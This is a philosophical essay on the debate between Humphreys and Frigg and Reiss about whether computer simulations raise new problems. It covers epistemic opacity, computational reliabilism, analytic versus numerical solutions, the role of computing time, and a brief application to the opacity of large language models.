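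They also ask what kind of impossibility Humphreys meant. It can't be logical, because a person checking 10¹⁸ steps involves no contradiction. Metaphysical impossibility would require a theory of human essence, and physical impossibility would depend on which physical theory we adopt. They settle for a common-sense reading, on which people have finite time, space and mental capacity. This fits Humphreys' examples but leaves the boundary for groups as vague as before.

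If knowing a result required surveying every step, scientists would know almost nothing from simulations. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion with *computational reliabilism*, which they adapt from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Likewise, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even if she cannot follow it. There are four sources of evidence for its reliability:

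- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which tests whether different models give the same result
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

As an example of robustness, they cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing linked populations. Unlike Goldman, they require the researcher to have reasons to think that these sources are themselves reliable. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

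Computational reliabilism directly answers the anthropocentric predicament by explaining how people can evaluate a process they cannot follow. But it also gives some reason to doubt the claim of novelty, because Goldman developed reliabilism for perception, memory and ordinary reasoning, and it needed only a modest amendment to cover computers. It is harder to show that a particular simulation is reliable, especially where modellers cannot separate verification from validation.

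### Checking is not understanding

Both definitions may miss an important way in which a simulation can be opaque. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She may still not see why one step led to another, or what would have happened if a variable had been different, so the simulation can remain opaque to her in the ordinary sense of the word.

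Beisbart also finds a dilemma in Humphreys' phrase "epistemically relevant elements". If the elements are large, such as the state of the model at a given time, they are relevant, but a scientist can know their outcomes. If they are as small as single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant. He thinks Durán and Formanek avoid this dilemma, because nobody can check the whole computation by hand however we divide it, but he says that opacity in their sense is then just the familiar difficulty of verification.

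He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. One of his examples is the climate model HadCM3, which predicted a global average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. Scientists can know why the model gave that figure, in the sense that they know its starting state and equations and have good evidence that the program solves them. They would find it far harder to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. The Game of Life is opaque in the same way, despite its very simple rules.

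This definition is closer to what worries scientists, but it makes opacity less distinctive of simulation. People can also fail to understand a model they solved on paper, so simulation would differ from older methods only in how hard it is to understand.

In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024), Iñaki San Pedro also argues that opacity comes in degrees, even on Humphreys' definitions. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and a person can learn more about it over time. If a process is essentially opaque to an agent, that agent cannot reduce its opacity below some minimum.

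His example is a pendulum of length L, whose angle θ obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A computer can solve this numerically. For small swings, an expert can replace sin θ by θ, and the solution is then a simple cosine. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce opacity and sometimes eliminate it. But here the expert has changed the problem. For swings of 10 degrees to either side, the simpler equation gives the period to within about 0.2%, but for swings of 90 degrees the true period is about 18% longer. San Pedro himself raises the possibility that the opacity has only moved into the expert's judgement.

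Ramón Alvarado (2021), by contrast, argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from an agent's limitations nor changes with them. If he is right, a cleverer or faster scientist would not remove it. Opacity would then be harder to dismiss as a human weakness, but it would also be less closely linked to Humphreys' argument, which starts from the difference between human and machine abilities.

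### A reply open to Frigg and Reiss

Frigg and Reiss could answer Humphreys in two ways. Both are reconstructed from the general approach of their paper, and they did not make either argument about opacity themselves.

Frigg and Reiss could say that opacity is psychological, because it depends on how fast people think and how much they remember, and a being with a better memory would not have the problem. These limits do cause opacity, but measuring someone's memory will not tell us whether she is justified in believing a result she cannot check.

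Frigg and Reiss would do better to answer that the problem is familiar. Most people who use a microscope could not explain its optics, and most of what anyone knows comes from other people. Humphreys himself says that philosophers have long debated whether users need to know how an instrument works. The issue had also arisen in mathematics, where Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, because a computer had checked more than 1,000 configurations. Humphreys points out that simulations are older than computer-assisted proofs, but the philosophical problem was well known by the time he wrote.

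The parallels are imperfect. Unlike a microscope, a simulation usually has no contact with its target. And a witness normally knows what she is reporting, or heard it from someone who does. In *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, Alvarado (2020) accepts part of each side's case. He argues that simulations are a special kind of instrument and not a *sui generis* way of doing science, which supports Frigg and Reiss. But he denies that we can trust them as we trust expert testimony, or simply because we have no reason to doubt them. He thinks we need evidence that they work, as we do for other instruments.

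If so, the standard for trusting a simulation is old, and what matters is whether scientists can meet it. They often can when they have independent ways to check the results. The best case for novelty is a simulation that nobody can follow and whose results nobody can check independently.

### Opacity in 2026

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to large language models under the name "Humphreys opacity". He calls a process opaque if the responsible person cannot follow its steps, from a known input to a known and useful output, in time to act. This definition drops Humphreys' reference to the agent's nature and makes opacity largely a matter of costs and benefits. Schliesser says that neither users nor engineers can follow a language model's steps in real time.

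Schliesser does not think this opacity is new in kind. In *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), he traces the problem to Rousseau, who saw in 1755 that a ruler cannot survey a whole nation and must rely on officials. The officials' work is then opaque to the ruler too, so the ruler needs someone to monitor them. For Schliesser, language models intensify this old problem of government, partly by making it harder to trace a failure to its cause, as investigators do after an air crash. In a comment on Schliesser's June post, D. S. Battistoli objected that a ruler can send an auditor to question officials afterwards, whereas no auditor can reconstruct how a language model reached its output. Schliesser welcomed the distinction but did not rule out that future methods would make the models easier to audit. If Battistoli is right, the novelty is that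 the work can no longer be checked afterwards, which is a narrower claim than Humphreys'.

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) reach a similar conclusion about science. The Event Horizon Telescope images black holes by combining data from radio dishes around the world, and algorithms fill the gaps in the sparse data. The astronomers trust the ring in their images because it appears across different imaging methods, and they distrust bright spots whose positions change with the method. Doboszewski and Elder argue that opaque machine-learning methods could also be used, as long as other methods independently check the results. They compare this with trusting a microscope without knowing how it works, so on their account this kind of opacity needs no new epistemology.

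Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers tested these models against eleven observational constraints, and none of the standard models met them all. Six experimental models did at first, but each failed at least one constraint when the astronomers ran the simulations for longer. Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because scientists cannot confidently say which features of a model account for its successes and failures. This opacity has little to do with the number of steps, since someone who had checked every step could still be unable to say which features were responsible. It is closer to Beisbart's opacity than to Humphreys', and closer still to Duhem's problem, which predates computers.

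## How simulations are applied, and the role of time and practical limits

Humphreys also defended the semantic claim, that simulations require a new analysis of how models relate to the world. Frigg and Reiss test this claim on a double pendulum, a bob on an arm with two branches joined by a hinge. When the hinge is locked, the arm swings like an ordinary pendulum, and its equation has an analytic solution. When the hinge is free, the angle α between the branches also varies, and the equations have no analytic solution, so a computer has to calculate the motion numerically.

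Frigg and Reiss argue that freeing the hinge does not change what the equations mean. The symbol α still stands for the angle between the branches, x for the bob's position and p for its momentum. These quantities now vary differently over time, but that is a mathematical difference. If a mathematician invented a new class of functions, as easy to write down as sines, and one of them solved the equation, they say this would be an important advance in mathematics, but nobody would have to rethink how the model relates to the pendulum.

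Something similar happened with the ordinary pendulum. For large swings without friction, the exact solution uses elliptic functions, which Niels Abel and Carl Jacobi developed in the 1820s. Their work made the motion easier to study but did not change what the symbol for the angle meant, so Frigg and Reiss are right about meaning.

### Theories and calculations

Frigg and Reiss conclude that it is a "non-issue" whether simulations make either of the two main philosophical views of theories obsolete. On the *syntactic view*, a theory is a set of sentences, ideally a few axioms and everything that follows from them. Scientists apply it by deducing predictions. On the *semantic view*, a theory is a family of models, and the language used to express it doesn't matter. For example, Newton's theory of the pendulum is roughly the collection of motions that his laws allow, whether a physicist describes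 them with angles or with horizontal and vertical coordinates. Frigg and Reiss argue that if either view works for the locked pendulum, it works for the free one too.

Humphreys replies that this answers a narrower question than his. Semantics deals with what a theory's terms refer to and when its sentences are true. Application includes getting from the theory to results that scientists can compare with data, and a theory can have a complete semantics and still be impossible to apply. He objects that the semantic view ignores how scientists write their equations, even though this often determines whether they can solve them.

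A small calculation shows why the form matters. These two expressions are equal for every positive x:

√(x + 1) − √x
1 / (√(x + 1) + √x)

Suppose a computer keeps eight significant digits and x is 100 million. The computer rounds x + 1 back to 100 million, so the first expression gives 0. The second gives 1/20,000, or 0.00005, which is correct to eight digits. The expressions are mathematically equivalent, but a program that uses the first may fail.

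However, a clerk working with eight-figure tables would have had the same trouble. The form of an equation matters to anyone who calculates, so if this is a gap in the semantic view, it existed before computers. A defender could also say that the semantic view was only meant to explain what theories are.

Humphreys objects to the syntactic view on the grounds that simulation replaces the deduction of a prediction from axioms with a process on a real machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes too far in concluding that some ways of applying theories "vastly outstrip the inferential power of logical deduction". Simulations outstrip only the deduction that people can carry out in practice. As Durán and Formanek remark, computational processes seem to be deductive. In the program for the planet's orbit, each new position follows by arithmetic from the rule and the starting values.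 The modeller does take a non-deductive step earlier, by replacing a continuous law with separate time steps, but people who calculate by hand do that too.

Humphreys' better example is the design of computers. He grants that the syntactic view can accommodate complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the number of computing steps grows with input size. But he doubts that it can accommodate differences between kinds of machine. If quantum computers make some intractable problems tractable, scientists will be able to apply theories they cannot apply now, even though the theories' axioms and their consequences will be the same.

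This shows that the two views are incomplete, but not that either is false. In the abstract of the 2019 reprint, Humphreys writes that they "address different problems" from those of computational science. Frigg and Reiss could agree, since they had said that simulations do not clash with either view. They had also considered the broader sense of application, but thought it only restated the fact that some equations need numerical solutions. Humphreys thinks this leaves out opacity, time and practical limits, so his case for a new account of application depends on those three.

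### An exact solution of little use

Humphreys disagrees that the mathematician's new function would change nothing. He says an analytic solution would remove the opacity between the model and its application. Frigg and Reiss themselves point out that simulation results are often less revealing than analytic solutions, because people cannot read a system's general features off simulation results. But an exact solution doesn't always remove opacity.

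The three-body problem is a good test. When two of the bodies collide, the equations give infinite velocities and break down. The Finnish astronomer Karl Sundman published a way round this in 1912, which Yeomans (1966) explains step by step in *Exposition of Sundman's Regularization of the Three Body Problem*. Sundman replaced time with a new variable that lets the solution continue smoothly through a collision of two bodies. A second change of variable deals with any number of such collisions. He also proved that all three bodies can collide at once only if the system's angular momentum is zero. Apart from that case, he could write the positions of the bodies, and time itself, as convergent series in powers of the new variable. According to a review of *The dramatic episode of Sundman* (2010), mathematicians including Henri Poincaré had thought a solution in this form impossible.

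Yeomans found that the series converge extremely slowly. *An Old Galactic Result* (2014), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, makes the consequence plain: a useful level of precision takes so many terms that the solution has little practical value. A more familiar series has a milder form of this problem:

π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

The formula is exact, but after a million terms the sum is still wrong in the sixth decimal place. An astronomer who has Sundman's solution still needs a simulation to predict where three bodies will be next year. If a computer added up enough of his terms, she could not follow that calculation, just as she cannot follow the simulation.

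Humphreys could reply that Sundman's series is not an analytic solution in the usual sense. Cesco, in *Sundman's series and related problems*, calls it exact in the sense of the theory of analytic functions, but not in the sense of Euler and Lagrange. However, the mathematician in Frigg and Reiss's example could name the series and write it down just as we write a sine. The sine is also the sum of an infinite series, and it is useful because that series converges quickly and people know how sines behave.

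So an analytic solution removes opacity only if people can calculate its values and use it to understand how the system behaves. Humphreys' reply is too strong, but the example supports his broader view that what people can do with a solution matters more than whether one exists.

Humphreys adds that even if new mathematics one day replaced simulations, they would still be of philosophical interest because science cannot do without them now. He compares them to Ptolemy's methods for computing planetary orbits, which still interest philosophers. That is true, but Frigg and Reiss doubted that the problems were new, not that they were interesting.

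### Computing time and represented time

Humphreys holds that a program becomes a simulation only when it runs on a suitable machine, and running takes time. He thinks this is one source of essential opacity.

Humphreys' earliest definition of simulation covered any computer method for exploring mathematical models where analytic methods are unavailable, and did not mention time. Hartmann (1996), in *The World as a Process*, objected that scientists use the word "simulation" only for models of systems that change over time. He also pointed out that a simulation can help even when an analytic solution exists, for example by showing the result on a screen. He defined simulation as the imitation of one process by another, which made time essential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. I. G. Hughes then objected that this definition leaves out simulations that mimic a system's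 structure rather than its dynamics.

Under Humphreys' 2004 definition, a system S provides a *core simulation* of an object or process B if S is a physical computing device that works through the solutions of a computational model over time, and the model correctly represents B, either dynamically or statically. (The encyclopedia misprints the last word as "statistically".) A *full simulation* adds a second process, which presents the solutions in a suitable order. In a simulation of a planet's orbit, the core simulation is the machine's calculation of successive positions. Displaying those positions as a moving dot, or as a finished ellipse, makes it a full simulation.

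The word "correctly" creates a difficulty, because running a climate model that represented the climate wrongly would not count as simulating the climate. Alvarado avoids this by requiring only that people design the model to mimic its target, or suppose that it does.

Humphreys says he holds Hartmann's view "in a rather different form", which fits the altered version mentioned in Frigg and Reiss's preprint. When he complains that they set Hartmann's definition aside, he also overlooks their second reason for doing so, which was that their criticisms did not depend on distinguishing simulations from other numerical methods.

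He also says that they fail to address the role of time, although he later acknowledges that they recognise its two roles. One is the time that the machine takes to compute. The other is the time that the output represents. Frigg and Reiss could not see why computing time should matter to what a simulation represents. They wondered whether Humphreys meant that it somehow stands for the time that passes in the world, and they gave several reasons why that would be false:

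- Some simulations represent static objects, and some calculate purely mathematical quantities in which time plays no part.
- In a simulation of an orbit, each position comes with a time label, and only the label represents time in the world.
- A computer may take longer to calculate some stretches of the orbit than others, even if they last equally long in reality.

For example, a program that simulates a very elongated orbit may need smaller time steps near the sun to stay accurate, so it uses the most computing time per simulated week where the planet moves fastest.

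Humphreys rejects this mimetic reading too. He says the core simulation need not mirror the timing of events in the world, which is why the output needs separate attention. He treats the reading as Frigg and Reiss's mistake, but they had offered it only as a guess at his meaning and called it false themselves.

To show that decisions about the output matter, Humphreys mentions updating schedules in agent-based models. Suppose two neighbours disagree, and each adopts the other's opinion whenever they differ. With synchronous updating, both change at once, so they swap opinions and never agree. With asynchronous updating, one changes first, and they agree from then on. The schedule matters, as Humphreys says, but it is an assumption about when the agents act, and nobody needs a computer to see its effect here. Frigg and Reiss could count it as part of the model.

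They also argue that a moving image contains exactly the same information as an ordered list, so our preference for the image is psychological. Yet the presentation can affect what someone knows, because a person who cannot make sense of a list of a million positions may see at once from the image that a moon is spiralling inwards. Scientists also learn from graphs and from films made through microscopes, so this effect isn't peculiar to simulation.

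### Predictions that come too late

Computing time matters most for prediction, because a prediction has to come before the event, while a deduction is still valid if it is finished late. Humphreys points out that a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for prediction. He argues that philosophers of science cannot ignore actual running time, as logicians can when they study how the number of steps grows. He concludes that philosophers of science cannot separate philosophical questions about computational science from technological ones.

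This problem is also older than the computer. In a 1922 book, Lewis Fry Richardson described calculating by hand the change in air pressure over six hours of a day in 1910. The work took him about six weeks, and the answer was badly wrong. Philosophers had also noticed that timing matters. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that explanations and predictions have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event has happened. They regarded this difference as merely pragmatic, whereas Humphreys makes timing part of what a prediction is.

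### What people could do in principle

Frigg and Reiss argue that the time labels would still represent time in the world even if a future computer could calculate all the states "in no time at all". Humphreys dismisses their remark about such a computer as "a philosophical fantasy", but their argument works whether or not anyone could build one.

Humphreys' criticism applies better to the philosopher Manfred Stöckler, who wrote in 2000 that people could, in principle, get every result of a simulation without a computer. Humphreys replies that such claims idealise the knower, since the calculations would take far more time and patience than any real person has. Philosophers may idealise people, but they have to show that the idealisation suits their purpose, just as economists have had to reconsider their perfectly rational agents. Humphreys accepts in-principle arguments when the aim is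 to show that some knowledge is impossible. That makes sense, because we can't know anything that an ideal knower can't, although an ideal knower may be able to know things that we can't.

Stöckler's point still has some merit. If an ideal clerk could do the whole calculation, the computer is not using a new kind of inference. That supports Frigg and Reiss, but it doesn't show whether a scientist who cannot do the calculation is justified in trusting the result.

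The last sentence of Humphreys' argument looks incomplete as printed in *Synthese*: "just as humans cannot in principle see atoms, neither can humans in principle". Durán and Formanek suggest that he meant one "in principle" to be "in practice". The sentence would then be grammatical, but it would mean that humans can see atoms neither in practice nor in principle, which adds nothing to the argument about simulation.

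The words "just as" suggest that Humphreys was comparing two different things, so he may have left out a phrase at the end, perhaps "follow the computations in a simulation". On that reading, he is claiming that human nature prevents us from following a simulation. This would fit his definition of essential opacity, but not his statement that nobody can follow the computations "in practice". The comparison would also be poor, because no amount of time would enable the naked eye to see an atom, whereas a person can easily check any single step of a computation and cannot follow the whole only because there are too many steps.

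### Whether practical limits matter to philosophy

Record's *Technology and Epistemic Possibility* gives a reason to think that the practical limits Humphreys describes matter to philosophy as well as to science. Philosophers usually start from the idea that a claim is epistemically possible for a person if she doesn't know it to be false. Record objects that "4 + 3 = 9" would then be possible for anyone who had never thought about it. Adding a requirement that she reflect carefully is too vague, since that could mean five minutes or five years.

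Sometimes reflection isn't enough either. If Record phones a colleague to ask whether a letter has arrived, he expects the colleague to check the post, not just say that it's possible. He therefore argues that what it is possible for a person to know depends partly on the evidence she is both responsible for gathering and able to gather. What she can gather depends on the technology available to her.

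By this standard, a forecaster who called a storm possible without calculating anything was not negligent in 1910, but one who ignored the available simulations today would be. Computers have changed what forecasters can responsibly claim, so practical limits affect justification and do matter to philosophy. But the same principle applies in both cases, and it applies equally to telescopes and the postal service, so it gives simulation no special status.

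Record also discusses a historical dispute that affects Humphreys' novelty claim. Humphreys dates the change to the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo calculations on electronic computers and John Mauchly suggested using the early computer ENIAC to solve equations step by step. Record reports that Galison thought nothing could have replaced ENIAC in the work on nuclear weapons. The historian Jon Agar replied that scientists usually proposed using computers while existing methods could still do the job. If Agar is right about these early calculations, they were within human ability in practice, and the inaccessibility that Humphreys considers new must have developed later, as computers became faster. Humphreys thinks the exact date is unimportant, but a later date would mean that electronic computing was not enough by itself to produce the new problem.
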